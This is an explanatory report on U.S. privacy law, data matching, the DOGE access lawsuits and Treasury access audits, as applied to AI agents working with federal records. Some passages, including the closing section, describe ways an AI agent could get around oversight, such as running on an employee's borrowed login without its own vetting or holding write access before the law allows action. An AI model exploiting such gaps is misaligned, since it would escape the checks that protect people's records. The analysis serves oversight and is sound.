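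The definition also excludes matches in which an agency uses only records from its own systems, unless the purpose is to take adverse action against federal personnel. If the Social Security Administration compares its own death records with its own retirement payments, the five steps generally don't apply, though other benefit laws may still require notice. This gap matters more as agencies combine their data. An agency that gathered several agencies' records into one system of its own could argue that every later comparison was internal. Gathering the records would involve disclosures that need an exception, but afterward the matching rules might no longer protect the people in the system.

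### The waiver for payment checks

The Fiscal Service runs Do Not Pay, which agencies use to check payees against databases of deaths, debts and other reasons not to pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* explains that Do Not Pay relies on data matching. The Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019 lets the head of the agency that runs Do Not Pay waive the requirement for a written matching agreement, after consulting OMB.

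Trump ordered greater use of that power in March 2025. OMB director Russell Vought set out the terms in August, and the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Waiver of Computer Matching Agreements for Do Not Pay* (2025) announced a waiver from 10 September 2025 to 10 September 2029. It covers matches whose only purposes are to prevent and recover improper payments through Do Not Pay. Eligible spending includes grants, medical care, insurance claims and tax refunds, but not salaries, travel or rent.

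Under the waiver, agencies must still verify matches independently, notify individuals, publish the program in the Federal Register, and report it to OMB and Congress, according to *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay* (Vought, 2025). They must also sign a data sharing agreement with the Treasury that covers the data elements, verification, security, limits on copying, and the return or destruction of records.

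Some checks no longer apply. The new agreement need not include an estimate of savings, an assessment of the records' accuracy or GAO's right of access. The 18-month limit, which applied to the old agreement, is also gone. The Data Integrity Board apparently has no matching agreement left to approve, although it must still review matching programs every year. An agency can therefore run a match for up to four years without the periodic renewal that would have required officials to consider whether it still worked. The Treasury must report to OMB each year on how well the arrangement prevents improper payments and protects privacy.

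Vought also standardised the routine use that lets agencies send records to the Treasury for these checks. Agencies had until 19 September 2025 to identify the relevant systems and propose the change. They may send only details directly relevant to the payment check, and Vought gave health records as an example of unneeded information. He added that agencies should not design their practices to avoid the Privacy Act.

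Agencies are using the waiver widely. In May 2026 the Treasury gave notice of a match covering about 40 of its own programs, according to NACo's *Treasury publishes new Do Not Pay matching program notice*. In September the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave notice of a match covering all the grant recipients it pays through its Payment Management System. Under the process described in HHS's *Privacy Act of 1974; Matching Program* (2026), Do Not Pay reports a possible match and names the database it came from, and the agency that made the grant then reviews the information and decides whether to act. This division of labour would suit an AI tool fairly well.

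### A worked example: payments to the dead

Suppose the Fiscal Service wants an AI agent to compare Social Security death records with the VA's disability payments and suspend payment to everyone who appears in both. Even if an AI agent does the comparing, this is a matching program because it compares two agencies' records to check eligibility for a federal benefit.

In February 2026 Trump signed the U.S. Congress' *Ending Improper Payments to Deceased People Act* (2026), which requires the Social Security Administration to supply its death data to Do Not Pay as far as feasible. It takes effect on 27 December 2026, just before the existing temporary authority expires at the end of the year, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *With Rising Concerns Over Fraud, Taxpayer Protection Legislation to Halt Improper Payments* (2026). Sharing the VA's payment records requires separate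 legal authority, which the standard routine use provides if the VA has added it to the right notice.

If the payments fall in an eligible category, the waiver then exempts the agencies from the need for a full matching agreement. They must still sign the data sharing agreement, report to OMB and Congress, and wait for the 30-day public comment period to end. If the agent's model runs on a company's servers, they must also ensure that this arrangement complies with the agreement's limits on copying and passing on records.

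The agent can now compare the records and produce a list, which requires only a read-only account. It can't lawfully suspend anyone yet, because Congress banned suspensions before verification and notice, and the waiver leaves that ban in place. The board's shortcut for benefit amounts doesn't appear to apply either, since a date of death is not an amount that another agency paid.

Someone must therefore verify each match, but it may not have to be a human. The U.S. Code requires that "the agency" has verified the information and does not specify how, so an agency could argue that a second AI agent may do it by checking a state death certificate or contacting a hospital. Asking another model to look at the same two databases would probably not count as "independent" verification, because it would repeat any error in the death record. How much of the work an agency can automate is legally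 unsettled.

After verification, the VA writes to the veteran and waits before stopping payments, in case the person is alive. This gives a living veteran who shares a name with someone who has died, or whose number a clerk mistyped, time to reply. If the veteran is dead, another payment may go to their account during the wait, and the government then has to recover it.

Congress also tried to reduce errors at the source. By law, the Social Security Administration may not add a death to the shared records without "clear and convincing evidence", and if it finds a mistake, it must notify the agencies that receive the data. The correction helps only if the agent uses it. An agent working from a copy of the records it made last month would still treat the veteran as dead.

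Once the waiting period has passed without a successful challenge, the matching rules do not prevent software from carrying out the suspension. Other rules, including OMB's policy on high-impact AI, determine whether a person must approve it first. If the agency gave the agent write access from the start, it would be relying on the agent's instructions alone to keep the agent from breaking the law before the waiting period ended.

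### Tax records, privacy assessments and security

Section 6103 of the tax code protects tax records more strictly than the Privacy Act does. Returns and the information drawn from them are confidential unless the tax code itself authorises disclosure, so an agency can't allow disclosure by publishing a routine use. An official who willfully discloses them without authority commits a felony and faces up to five years in prison, while the penalty under the Privacy Act is a fine.

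Congress exempted several kinds of tax matching from the Privacy Act's matching rules, including matches for tax administration and for intercepting some refunds. A comparison of tax data can therefore be exempt from the five steps and still violate section 6103. This is a particular problem for AI agents using merged databases, because they may be unable to identify a column as tax return data unless someone has labelled it.

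The E-Government Act of 2002 also requires an agency to complete a privacy impact assessment before it develops or procures technology that collects, maintains or disseminates identifiable information. The agency must also complete one before it uses technology to ask ten or more people the same new questions. GAO describes the assessment as an analysis of how a system collects, stores, shares and manages personal information.

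Buying an AI agent that will handle personal records clearly fits that description. It's less clear whether the description covers giving credentials and tools to a chatbot that the agency already owns and has assessed. The software may be the same, but an assessment written for a program that reads pasted text won't describe one that searches a benefits database. The sensible course is to treat the new access as a new system, though an agency in a hurry could argue that it hasn't procured anything.

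The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires each agency to run an agency-wide security program with protections proportionate to the risk, and to follow NIST standards, including its catalogue of security controls. FISMA applies to AI agents more easily than the Privacy Act does because it covers systems and information, whether or not the user is an "employee". But complying with FISMA does not give an agency the legal authority to share records. Without that authority, sharing them with an AI agent is unlawful even if the connection is encrypted and the agent has been carefully tested.

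### What Executive Order 14243 can change

On 20 March 2025, two months after creating DOGE, Trump signed an order against "information silos". The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025) extends the "full and prompt access" of the DOGE order to any federal officials whom the president or agency heads designate to find waste, fraud and abuse. It also directs agencies to share records with one another, consolidate them, and seek "unfettered access" to data from state programs that receive federal money, including data in outside companies' databases.

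As in the DOGE order, Trump overrode only the earlier orders and rules that a president can change directly. He gave agencies 30 days to rescind or modify guidance that impeded data access, and had them review other regulations on it, including their system of records notices, and recommend changes.

The order can also affect how the Privacy Act works in practice. An agency head who assigns an employee to look for fraud may give that employee a need to see certain records. A push for more sharing can lead agencies to publish new routine uses. Because the Act lets an agency keep information for a purpose required by executive order, a president can issue an order that expands what an agency may keep. Trahan's office wants Congress to remove that power.

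Trump could not, however, turn a Treasury official into an employee of the Social Security Administration, make an incompatible use compatible, or cancel the right to notice before a benefit stops. Nor could he override section 6103. Like the DOGE order, this one is subject to existing law, so it does not permit agencies to skip steps required by statute.

The *Eliminating Information Silos Act of 2025*, a House bill from Representative Erin Houchin, would give the order "the force and effect of law". The bill is one sentence long apart from its title, and its effect on the Privacy Act is debatable. Supporters of wider sharing could argue that a later statute prevails over an earlier one. But Congress would be enacting the order's repeated phrase "to the maximum extent consistent with law", which suggests that the Privacy Act would still control. The bill went to the House Committee on Oversight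 and Government Reform in December 2025.

### Gaps in the guidance, and proposals to change the Act

Agencies look to OMB for guidance on questions the statutes leave open. In March 2026, GAO found that OMB's guidance fully addressed two of the ten privacy challenges that GAO's panel of twelve experts had identified. Those two were training the workforce and expanding AI systems with privacy protections in place. The guidance partly addressed the other eight.

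OMB had not explained how to carry out a privacy impact assessment for AI, how to separate sensitive data from the rest of a dataset, or how to test a model without exposing personal data. It had set privacy rules for buying AI but no clear ones for AI that agencies build themselves. It also had not named the specific privacy risks agencies should look for. The experts' list of risks included AI that identifies people in supposedly anonymous data and AI that infers sensitive information from several harmless facts.

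GAO assessed documents, so its findings don't show how well any agency protects its records. The panel also met in January 2025, before DOGE's work had tested many of these rules. But in 2022, privacy officials at 20 of 24 large agencies had already told GAO that they had difficulty applying privacy requirements to new technologies such as AI. Thirteen of the 20 blamed a lack of guidance or of expertise.

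GAO recommended that OMB fill the gaps through new guidance or existing councils of agency officials. OMB did not comment. In July 2026, Marisol Cruz Cain, a GAO director, still called OMB's guidance "very lagging", MeriTalk reported.

Guidance can't change the Act's definitions, so some members of Congress want to amend them. Senator Ron Wyden and three colleagues introduced the *Privacy Act Modernization Act of 2025* on 31 March 2025. The bill would cover any group of records an agency controls, however the agency retrieves them, which would end the uncertainty about AI tools that search by topic. Employees could see a record only for a purpose the agency had published. Courts could order an agency to stop a violation, and damages would cover nonfinancial harm. A person who disclosed records for gain or malice could face ten years in prison.

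The bill would also extend the contractor clause to agreements that aren't contracts, including agreements between agencies. Most of its changes would take effect after two years, but those affecting DOGE and people working with it would apply at once. The bill went to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.

The U.S. Senate bill would not address some of the hardest questions about AI agents. The need-to-know exception would still cover "officers and employees" without specifying how much an agent may read on an employee's behalf. The bill would also keep the exclusion for matches within a single agency, so consolidating databases could still weaken the matching rules.

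Trahan's office proposed a more thorough rewrite of the Privacy Act in February 2026. It would replace the need-to-know and routine-use exceptions with a list of permitted purposes and set stricter rules for the riskier ones. This would work better for AI agents, because an agency can state an agent's purpose more easily than it can say whose duties the agent is performing. The office also argues that the present rules burden harmless uses of data without properly scrutinizing risky ones. It intends the proposals for discussion in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

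## What courts did when access was challenged

Unions, states and advocacy groups began suing within weeks of DOGE's arrival at the agencies. The Privacy Act offers only money for an unlawful disclosure, so most of them also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside agency action that is unlawful or arbitrary. They asked for preliminary injunctions, orders that last until a case ends, because someone could copy a database in minutes, long before the end of a lawsuit that can take years. To get one, a plaintiff has to show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour the order.

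Several district judges granted orders restricting DOGE's access in early 2025, and higher courts suspended or cancelled two of the broadest. A New York judge did not rule definitively until October 2026 that one agency had broken the law by giving DOGE access to its records.

### The Social Security injunction

When DOGE staff sought access to the Social Security Administration's systems in early 2025, career officials resisted and then resigned. A new acting head granted access. Two unions and the Alliance for Retired Americans, which together have seven million members, sued in Maryland. Judge Ellen Hollander temporarily cut off DOGE's access on 20 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 17 April.

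The district judge allowed DOGE limited access, on terms Justice Jackson described in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Social Security Administration v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees* (2025). The agency could give DOGE staff anonymised records once they had the usual training and background checks. It could also release particular records with names attached if DOGE explained in writing why it needed them. DOGE staff had to delete the personal information they already held, remove any software they had installed and stay out of the agency's computer code.

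These terms closely followed the agency's own practice. A former acting chief of staff had told the court that fraud reviews normally start with anonymised data, and that reviewers open identifiable files only where they find suspicious entries. Hollander repeatedly asked why DOGE needed more than that, and found the government's answers "imprecise, contradictory, and insufficient". When she asked for clarification, the government's lawyers declined to add anything.

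The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, voted nine to six on 30 April to leave the injunction in force. Judge Robert King wrote that DOGE had more access than all but a few of the agency's most trusted employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025). Judge Julius Richardson, who disagreed, later described it as the same access that dozens of other employees had. Both descriptions can be true, because dozens of employees are a small share of an agency with tens of thousands of staff.

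### The Supreme Court's stay

On 6 June 2025 the Supreme Court stayed the injunction, which had been in force for seven weeks. The stay allowed DOGE team members access to the records while the appeal continued, "in order for those members to do their work". The majority listed the four factors that govern stays and wrote that they favoured the government, but did not explain how.

Justice Elena Kagan would have refused the stay. Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, argued in dissent that the government had not shown any harm from waiting, beyond complaints that the lower courts were "micromanaging" the executive branch. The majority's order was so brief that lower-court judges later disagreed about how much it had settled. In September 2026, the administration also asked the Supreme Court for a stay in the case about the central citizenship database, *DHS v. League of Women Voters*.

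### What the government corrected

On 16 January 2026 the government filed a "Notice of Corrections to the Record" with Hollander. Several of the assurances it had given in early 2025 were false. The table follows King's later account of the notice in his dissent in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (Heytens, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026).

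| What the government had told the court | What it disclosed in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| The agency had complied with the March order. | DOGE's access lasted until about noon on 24 March, and one team member searched for personal information that morning. The agency later gave team members access to other personal records from 26 March to 2 April and from 9 April to 11 June. |
| It had fully disclosed which systems the team could use. | It had left out several, including a shared workspace and a data visualisation tool. |
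| No DOGE staff outside the agency's own team had ever had access to its records. | On 3 March a team member copied DOGE staff elsewhere on an email with an encrypted file, which the agency believes held information on about 1,000 people. |
| Safeguards prevented links to outside servers. | From 7 to 17 March the team shared agency data through Cloudflare, an outside company's server. |
| The team worked only on technology and on fraud, waste and abuse. | On 24 March a team member signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. |

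The law professor Steve Vladeck counted six material misstatements, five in declarations by Social Security staff and one in a Justice Department brief. The Supreme Court had granted its stay on the uncorrected record.

The government's lawyers gave a milder account in the Social Security Administration's *Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order* (2026). They wrote that nobody had used one of the two late grants of access, and that they had no evidence that anyone had used the other to open personal information. They had also seen no evidence that the political group received any data. But the agency could not determine what had gone through Cloudflare or whether it was still there, so the lack of evidence is only modestly reassuring. According to Law360's *SSA To Court* (2026), the agency made two referrals in December 2025 under the Hatch Act, which restricts political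 activity by federal employees.

The Cloudflare sharing and the emailed file came before Hollander's first order, so no injunction could have prevented them. The late access grants came after it. The agency certified on 24 March that it had complied, and two days later it gave a DOGE team member access to personal records again. A court order to cut off access works only if the agency can find every account and keep it closed. The same applies to AI agents, which may hold several keys and tokens for different systems.

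### The whistleblowers' allegations

In August 2025, Charles Borges, then the agency's chief data officer, alleged that DOGE staff had evidently authorised themselves to make a cloud copy of the Numident shortly after the Supreme Court's stay, and had put the copy beyond the agency's oversight. If he is right, they did what the injunction would have forbidden had it not been stayed.

The agency denied Borges's allegations, according to *Trump administration admits DOGE accessed personal Social Security data* (2026), a news report reposted by Rep. Larson's office. At the Fourth Circuit hearing in September 2025, government counsel stressed that there was no evidence anyone had compromised the data. Borges had no such evidence because, according to his report, he could not get into the server to check.

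In January 2026 a second whistleblower went to the agency's inspector general. The whistleblower reportedly alleged that a former DOGE engineer told colleagues he had copies of the Numident and another Social Security database, at least one on a thumb drive, and planned to share them with his new employer, a government contractor. The government responded that The Washington Post, which broke the story, had not independently confirmed it. In April 2026 Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson described the matter as an ongoing investigation and warned his colleagues not to lend legitimacy to untested accusations.

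### Standing

A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury. Fourth Circuit judges split twice over whether a person suffers such an injury when an official merely gains access to a database containing their file.

The question of access first came up in a case about the Treasury, the Education Department and the Office of Personnel Management. Five professional organisations and six individuals sued over DOGE's access to data that included tax records, health histories and bank account numbers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Early Block on DOGE Access to Data Vacated by Appeals Court*. They won an injunction, but the Fourth Circuit suspended it and then vacated it by two votes to one in August 2025. Judge Richardson wrote that the old privacy tort of intrusion upon seclusion concerns the distress of knowing that someone is engaged in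 "targeted snooping". In this case, each plaintiff's data was one row among millions in the databases.

In April 2026, nine of the full court's fifteen judges rejected that view in the Social Security case. Judge Toby Heytens compared the case to a psychiatrist giving a patient's private journal to the office janitor, who reads it. The patient has plainly been injured, he wrote, even though the janitor and the psychiatrist work in the same office. On the plaintiffs' theory, "DOGE is the nosy janitor." Heytens added that the intrusion itself is the harm, even if the victim never learns of it and the intruder tells no one.

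The full court also rejected Richardson's argument, made in the three-agency case, that a plaintiff who must win several independent issues faces a "multiplicative problem". With a 75 percent chance on each of five issues, the chance of winning all five is 0.75⁵, or about 24 percent. His five issues were standing, whether there was a final agency action to review, whether the Administrative Procedure Act allows Privacy Act claims at all, how to judge an agency's claim of need, and irreparable harm. Heytens replied that judges cannot put reliable numbers on such questions and that the issues may not be independent. Richardson's multiplication is correct if they are independent, but 24 percent is too low if, for example, a judge who accepts that access alone is an injury is also more likely to think that injury hard to repair.

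Less than two weeks later, the court declined to reconsider the three-agency decision, according to *4th Circ. Won't Rehear Spat Over DOGE's Agency Data Access* (Harrison, 2026). The earlier plaintiffs' loss stood, although the full court had just rejected the decision's reasoning on standing.

### Irreparable harm

Although the Social Security plaintiffs had standing, the Fourth Circuit vacated the injunction on 10 April 2026, by nine votes to six, because the plaintiffs had not shown that they were likely to suffer irreparable harm.

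Heytens, writing on this point for himself and two colleagues, accepted that unlawful access could be a real injury, but thought a court could repair it later by awarding damages under the Privacy Act or by ordering the people involved to destroy the data and anything derived from it. He also pointed out that the injunction was not protecting anyone, because the Supreme Court had stayed it. The other six judges in the majority agreed that the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm, but relied mainly on the stay. Richardson wrote for them that the Supreme Court had already answered the question in this case.

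All nine judges reviewed the injunction on the record Hollander had in April 2025, which did not include the later corrections. Heytens called the government's admissions "alarming" in a footnote and left them for Hollander to consider.

King, dissenting for six judges, thought this rewarded the government for giving a court false information. The plaintiffs had warned from the start that DOGE staff would misuse the data. Hollander had rejected that argument as too speculative, and King noted that the corrections contained the evidence she lacked. He would have upheld the injunction even on the old record, because money cannot remedy ongoing access to people's most sensitive information. Judge James Wynn, writing for five of the six, added that when the Supreme Court issues an unexplained order, only the result binds lower courts.

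King seems to have the stronger argument about damages. A Privacy Act claim requires proof of financial loss, and few of the seven million members could show such a loss merely because a stranger was able to read their files. Heytens faulted the plaintiffs for making little effort to explain why damages would be inadequate, so better briefing might lead to a different answer. His other remedy, an order to destroy the data, assumed that a small, known group within the government held it, but the corrections cast doubt on that.

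Eleven days after the ruling, the government argued that the whole case was moot. It said a court could do nothing for the plaintiffs because everyone on the agency's DOGE team had left and the plaintiffs had not asked for damages. Yet the plaintiffs had, in effect, lost their injunction partly because they might claim damages later.

Hollander had meanwhile granted the plaintiffs discovery (the right to demand documents and testimony) in a 13 April order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland. The government objected that the case concerned the decision to grant access, not what anyone did with the data afterwards. On 26 June Hollander refused to withdraw the order. In Washington, a judge has allowed a proposed class action over federal employees' data to proceed, according to Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*.

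### Does modernisation justify a whole database?

Plaintiffs have challenged both conditions of the need-to-know exception, employment and need. In a case about the Labor Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Judge John Bates found the facts about DOGE staff's employment too disputed for either side to win without a trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status*.

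Richardson makes the best argument that DOGE needed the access. An engineer told to improve an old system does not know in advance where its faults are. He wrote, in a passage MeriTalk quoted, that requiring DOGE staff to explain beforehand exactly what information they need demands "something just short of clairvoyance". Anonymising the data can also hide the fault. If two people share a Social Security number because of a clerk's typing error, an engineer may need to see the real names and numbers to notice it.

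The best argument against whole-database access is that the Social Security Administration's own staff had long done the same kind of work without it. King found that working mainly from anonymised data might, at most, take DOGE longer. Hollander's terms also answer much of Richardson's clairvoyance argument, because she did not require a full list of files on the first day. An engineer who found an odd pattern in the anonymised data could describe it in writing and ask for those files. That would take some patience, but the engineer would not need to know in advance which files to request. Richardson's argument is much stronger against a rule that allows only one request.

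What the government can prove also matters. On 20 October 2026, Judge Denise Cote ruled in New York that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had violated the Privacy Act's limits on disclosure and its duty to keep records secure. Trujillo (2026), in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, quotes her finding that the record provided "no support" for the claim that a modernisation agenda had prompted the sweeping access. Government lawyers "barely defend" the access, according to Rogelberg's *Judge* (2026). OPM was one of the three agencies in the Fourth Circuit's August 2025 decision, but that court does not bind judges in New York, and Cote ruled on the merits after seeing the evidence.

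Her ruling came too late to stop the access, because the agency had already closed the accounts and many of the DOGE staff had left the government. Cote has not yet decided on a remedy, and the plaintiffs want the government to delete any copies that DOGE staff still hold, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026).

### Conditions on the Treasury's payment systems

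In a separate New York case, nineteen states sued over DOGE's access to the Treasury's payment systems. In February 2025 Judge Jeannette Vargas barred the DOGE team from payment records containing personal information. She thought the Treasury had probably acted arbitrarily by rushing the access through, and she told it to report on how it vetted and trained the team. In April she allowed one member access on condition that he completed his training and filed his financial disclosures. In May she allowed the others access on similar terms and stopped requiring the Treasury to ask her about each new member.

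Vargas's conditions applied mainly to the people seeking access, while most of Hollander's applied to the data. An agency cannot run a background check on an AI agent or collect its financial disclosures. The nearest equivalents are security testing and a named employee responsible for the agent. Limits on the data would work the same way whether a person or an AI agent requests the records.

### Tax data and immigration enforcement

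Judges had a clearer test to apply when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed in April 2025 to give immigration authorities the addresses of people under criminal investigation. Section 6103 of the tax code allows some disclosures for criminal cases, but the requesting agency must identify the taxpayer by name and address and give details of the investigation.

In May 2025 Judge Dabney Friedrich declined to block the agreement, because its terms followed those rules. A D.C. Circuit panel upheld her decision in February 2026. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, ruling in November 2025, considered how the agreement had worked in practice. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had asked about some 1.28 million people, and the IRS had supplied about 47,000 addresses. She blocked further sharing of that kind, finding that the IRS had accepted requests that lacked information the statute requires,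 including proper addresses for the taxpayers.

The outcomes conflict less than they seem to, because the judges were looking at different things, an agreement and its execution. Under section 6103, a judge can check a request against a list of requirements without deciding how much access an engineer "needs". Software can do part of this check. For example, an agency could program its tax database to refuse any request with a blank address field, however persuasive an AI agent's explanation was.

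### What remains open for AI agents

The plaintiffs in these cases objected to access by people, and the judges did not have to decide whether an AI agent's access injures anyone. Heytens's example also involves a human reader, the janitor who reads the journal. If an agent scans seven million files and shows an employee three of them, Heytens's reasoning suggests that the people in the other files might also have suffered an intrusion, because he treated the grant of unauthorised access as the injury. Richardson would presumably find even less snooping in a machine's scan than in an engineer's. But an agent can also write a profile of every person in a database with little effort, which would make it harder to dismiss each of them as one row among millions.

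It is also unclear how a judge would assess need. An agency might argue that an AI agent cannot know which records matter until it has looked at them. Richardson made the same point about engineers. But the counterargument is also stronger for agents, because software can make step-by-step requests quickly. An agent could work on anonymised data, file a short written reason for each record it needs in full, and wait for approval from a person or under a fixed rule. Hollander's terms would then take far less time to follow than DOGE's lawyers feared, although an employee who approves thousands of requests a day may stop reading them.

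The later remedies that Heytens relied on may be harder to apply when an agency has sent records to a company's AI model. A court can order eleven people to destroy their copies of a file, but copies may also remain in the company's logs or in an AI agent's stored notes. If anyone has used the records to train a model, deleting the original files does not remove what the model learned. Plaintiffs could use this to argue that the harm is irreparable, but they would need evidence of where the data went, and the Social Security plaintiffs did not get theirs until nine months after the injunction.

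When its DOGE team left, the Social Security Administration argued that the case against it was moot. An agency could also switch off an AI agent as soon as someone sued and make the same argument. Courts are often reluctant to dismiss a case if the defendant is free to resume the conduct, and restarting an agent takes much less effort than rehiring a team.

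## Approving a user's access: the audits of Treasury's payment systems

Judge Vargas required DOGE staff to finish their training before she let them back into the Treasury's payment records. The Treasury already had rules on training, screening, signatures and departures. In 2026 two auditors reported on how the Fiscal Service had applied those rules in early 2025. GAO concentrated on employee B, the only member of the Treasury's DOGE team with a personal login to the payment systems before Vargas eased her ban in April 2025. The Treasury's inspector general checked 20 users and reached a more favorable conclusion.

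### The steps before and after a login

The rules derive from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, a catalogue of safeguards for computer systems. An agency rates each system by the harm that would follow if its data leaked, became corrupted or became unavailable, and then chooses controls from the catalogue to match. NIST describes the controls as flexible and customizable, so agencies write many of the details themselves. At the Fiscal Service, a new user of a payment system should go through roughly these steps:

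1. Screening. The Treasury gives every position a sensitivity level and investigates the person who fills it accordingly.

2. Training. The user takes courses in security and privacy. People in specialised roles must take extra training before they get access.

3. Rules of behaviour. The bureau gives the user written rules, such as not copying data except as the job requires. Under the relevant control in the catalogue, PL-4, the user must acknowledge them in writing before the agency authorises access.

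4. Approval. Someone files a ticket that names the system and the level of access. The system's managers and security officers approve or refuse it.

5. Setting up the account. An administrator gives the account the permissions that the officials approved, and no others.

6. Departure. The system's owner removes the access within two business days. The person also has an exit interview about protecting what they have seen, and signs a document confirming it.

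### How GAO ran its audit

GAO picked 15 controls from the catalogue and compared them with the bureau's policies, tickets, account settings and logs. It dropped one because the bureau couldn't show whether employee B had ever worked from another site. The other 14 covered system access, system integrity, data confidentiality and monitoring.

One of the 14 did not apply because it concerns changes that staff make to a system, and the DOGE team made none. The bureau had fully implemented five of the other 13, partly implemented seven and failed to implement one.

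The five included blocking unauthorised software on laptops, encrypting laptop drives and collecting audit logs, which software does automatically. None of the five was an access control. The access controls depended much more on people remembering a step, and the bureau did not fully meet any of them. Software could fail too, as when the tool for stopping data leaks let employee B email an unencrypted payment file to another agency. GAO rated the access area overall as "partially implemented", which apparently gives some credit for partly met controls.

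The audit covered 20 January to 11 April 2025, but its ratings of controls describe only how the bureau handled one person, Employee B, over 16 days. Employee B joined the Treasury on 21 January and resigned on 6 February, and a court order kept the whole team out from 8 February. GAO did not assess the controls for the team member who watched over colleagues' shoulders, because that person had no account to check. GAO is preparing a second report on later access.

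### Employee B, control by control

The Treasury classed employee B's position as "special-sensitive", meaning the holder could do "inestimable damage" to national security. It checked fingerprints, reviewed a security questionnaire and granted an interim secret clearance on 22 January, one day after the appointment. A final clearance still required a background investigation. By 31 January employee B had accounts in the two main payment systems.

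GAO could not say whether this screening was enough, because the bureau had never defined how much screening a person needs before seeing all federal payment data. Treasury's policy sets sensitivity levels for jobs, not for systems.

Employee B never completed the required security training. Officials said they had given a briefing instead, but they could show only that a meeting took place, not what anyone discussed. They also argued that the training wasn't due yet, because employees have 60 days to complete it after getting access to a bureau computer. That deadline makes some sense for a new clerk with an email account, but it allows someone who can read the government's payment files within two weeks of arriving to work through the riskiest period without any training.

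Security officials allowed employee B to access the payment systems without a signed copy of the rules of behaviour. Employees are supposed to sign the rules to receive a laptop, so when officials saw that employee B had one, they assumed the signature existed. Once they realised that nobody had obtained it, they asked employee B to sign, but employee B resigned the same day without doing so.

The bureau cut off employee B's access on the day of the resignation, within its two-day limit. But nobody held an exit interview or obtained a signed acknowledgement of the employee's continuing duty to protect the data. Bureau officials thought the interview was Treasury's job, and Treasury officials agreed but hadn't held one. Policy also required someone to send the unsigned papers by overnight mail, but GAO found that neither office had followed up.

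### The read/write mistake

The right officials approved the request for employee B. The mistake came afterward, when an administrator gave the account read/write access to the Secure Payment System instead of read-only access.

The requester amended the ticket several times, in comments that switched between "read-only" and "read/write", and the last entry before approval asked for read/write. Treasury officials told GAO that the administrator was confused about what had been approved. The mistake is understandable, since anyone who treated the latest entry as current would have made it too. The approving officials apparently never stated the final access level clearly in one place, and the bureau had no process for later checking an account's permissions against the approval.

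The account had read/write access from 31 January until staff corrected it on 1 February. GAO found no changes to the data. According to bureau officials, employee B couldn't have made any, because the bureau didn't hand over the login details until a guided walkthrough of the system on 5 February, four days after the correction. Neither audit explains how staff caught the error so quickly.

### The inspector general's 20 users

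In June 2026 the Treasury Office of Inspector General called the bureau's access controls "generally adequate". It had checked 20 people who gained or lost access between October 2024 and February 2025 to the Secure Payment System, the Payment Automation Manager or the system for payments abroad. Staff had followed the relevant procedures for 19 of them.

The two audits differ mostly because one looked at ordinary users and the other at an extraordinary one, but they overlap. The inspector general's one exception was a Treasury employee who mistakenly received read/write access on 31 January, lost it on 1 February and first opened the system on 5 February. Those dates match employee B's exactly, so the auditors seem to have examined the same case and largely agreed on the facts.

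The other 19 users probably had a different experience because they went through the bureau's normal onboarding, which includes accepting the rules of behaviour. Officials told the inspector general that the Treasury employee had not. Onboarding can work well for years even if no later step confirms that a user has completed it. The missing check matters only when someone arrives by another route, because they can then get access without completing onboarding. GAO's findings therefore apply beyond this one unusual employee, since the bureau lacked the same checks for every user, even though most never needed them.

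Neither audit says that anyone pressured the bureau's staff. The dates do suggest a hurry, and Vargas had thought so too.

The inspector general did not count the read/write mistake as a finding, because staff fixed it in a day and the employee never used the write access. GAO treated it as evidence of a missing check and recommended adding one. GAO's approach is more useful for deciding whether to trust the process in the future, because the next user given the wrong permissions may already have a login.

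The inspector general checked whether users had completed training and reported no failures, although GAO found that employee B had not completed it. The inspector general may have accepted the 60-day deadline.

The result of 19 out of 20 also does not establish a failure rate of 5 percent. The inspector general drew random samples of payments but does not say it chose users at random. Even a random sample of 20 people could easily miss an uncommon problem.

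Another of the inspector general's findings suggests that the employee B mistake had wider causes. The bureau had no written procedure for changing a user's access to the Payment Automation Manager's database, which holds data on most federal payments. An official said that staff generally understood what to do. That may be true of experienced staff handling familiar requests, but it is less reassuring when the request in a ticket changes several times.

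### What the bureau has promised

GAO made six recommendations, five of them about access. The bureau agreed to require training before access and to confirm that an account's permissions match the approval. It took no clear position on the other three access recommendations, which covered screening, signatures and departures. It said the Treasury's security manual already set the minimum for screening. On signatures and departures, it argued that employee B worked for the Treasury, not the bureau.

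This is a weak defence. The data belonged to the bureau's systems regardless of who paid employee B's salary, and GAO pointed out that the bureau's own security procedures make no such distinction. The bureau has since moved towards accepting this. In its response to the inspector general, it promised to state that the rules of behaviour apply to all users regardless of employer. It also said that, before getting access, users would have to sign the rules or complete a training module on them that a system can verify.

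The bureau told the inspector general that it had also replaced its unwritten database procedure with a single written one for all its database platforms. The inspector general had not verified this when it published its audit.

In August 2026, GAO's website still listed all six of its recommendations as open. GAO lists a recommendation as open until it has confirmed what the agency has done, so the bureau may have made changes that GAO had not yet checked.

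### An AI agent on a borrowed login

If the new user is an AI agent, the easiest way to satisfy every step on paper is for an employee to lend it their own login, because the employee has already passed screening, taken the training and signed the rules. The AI agent then has access to the system, even though nobody has examined it.

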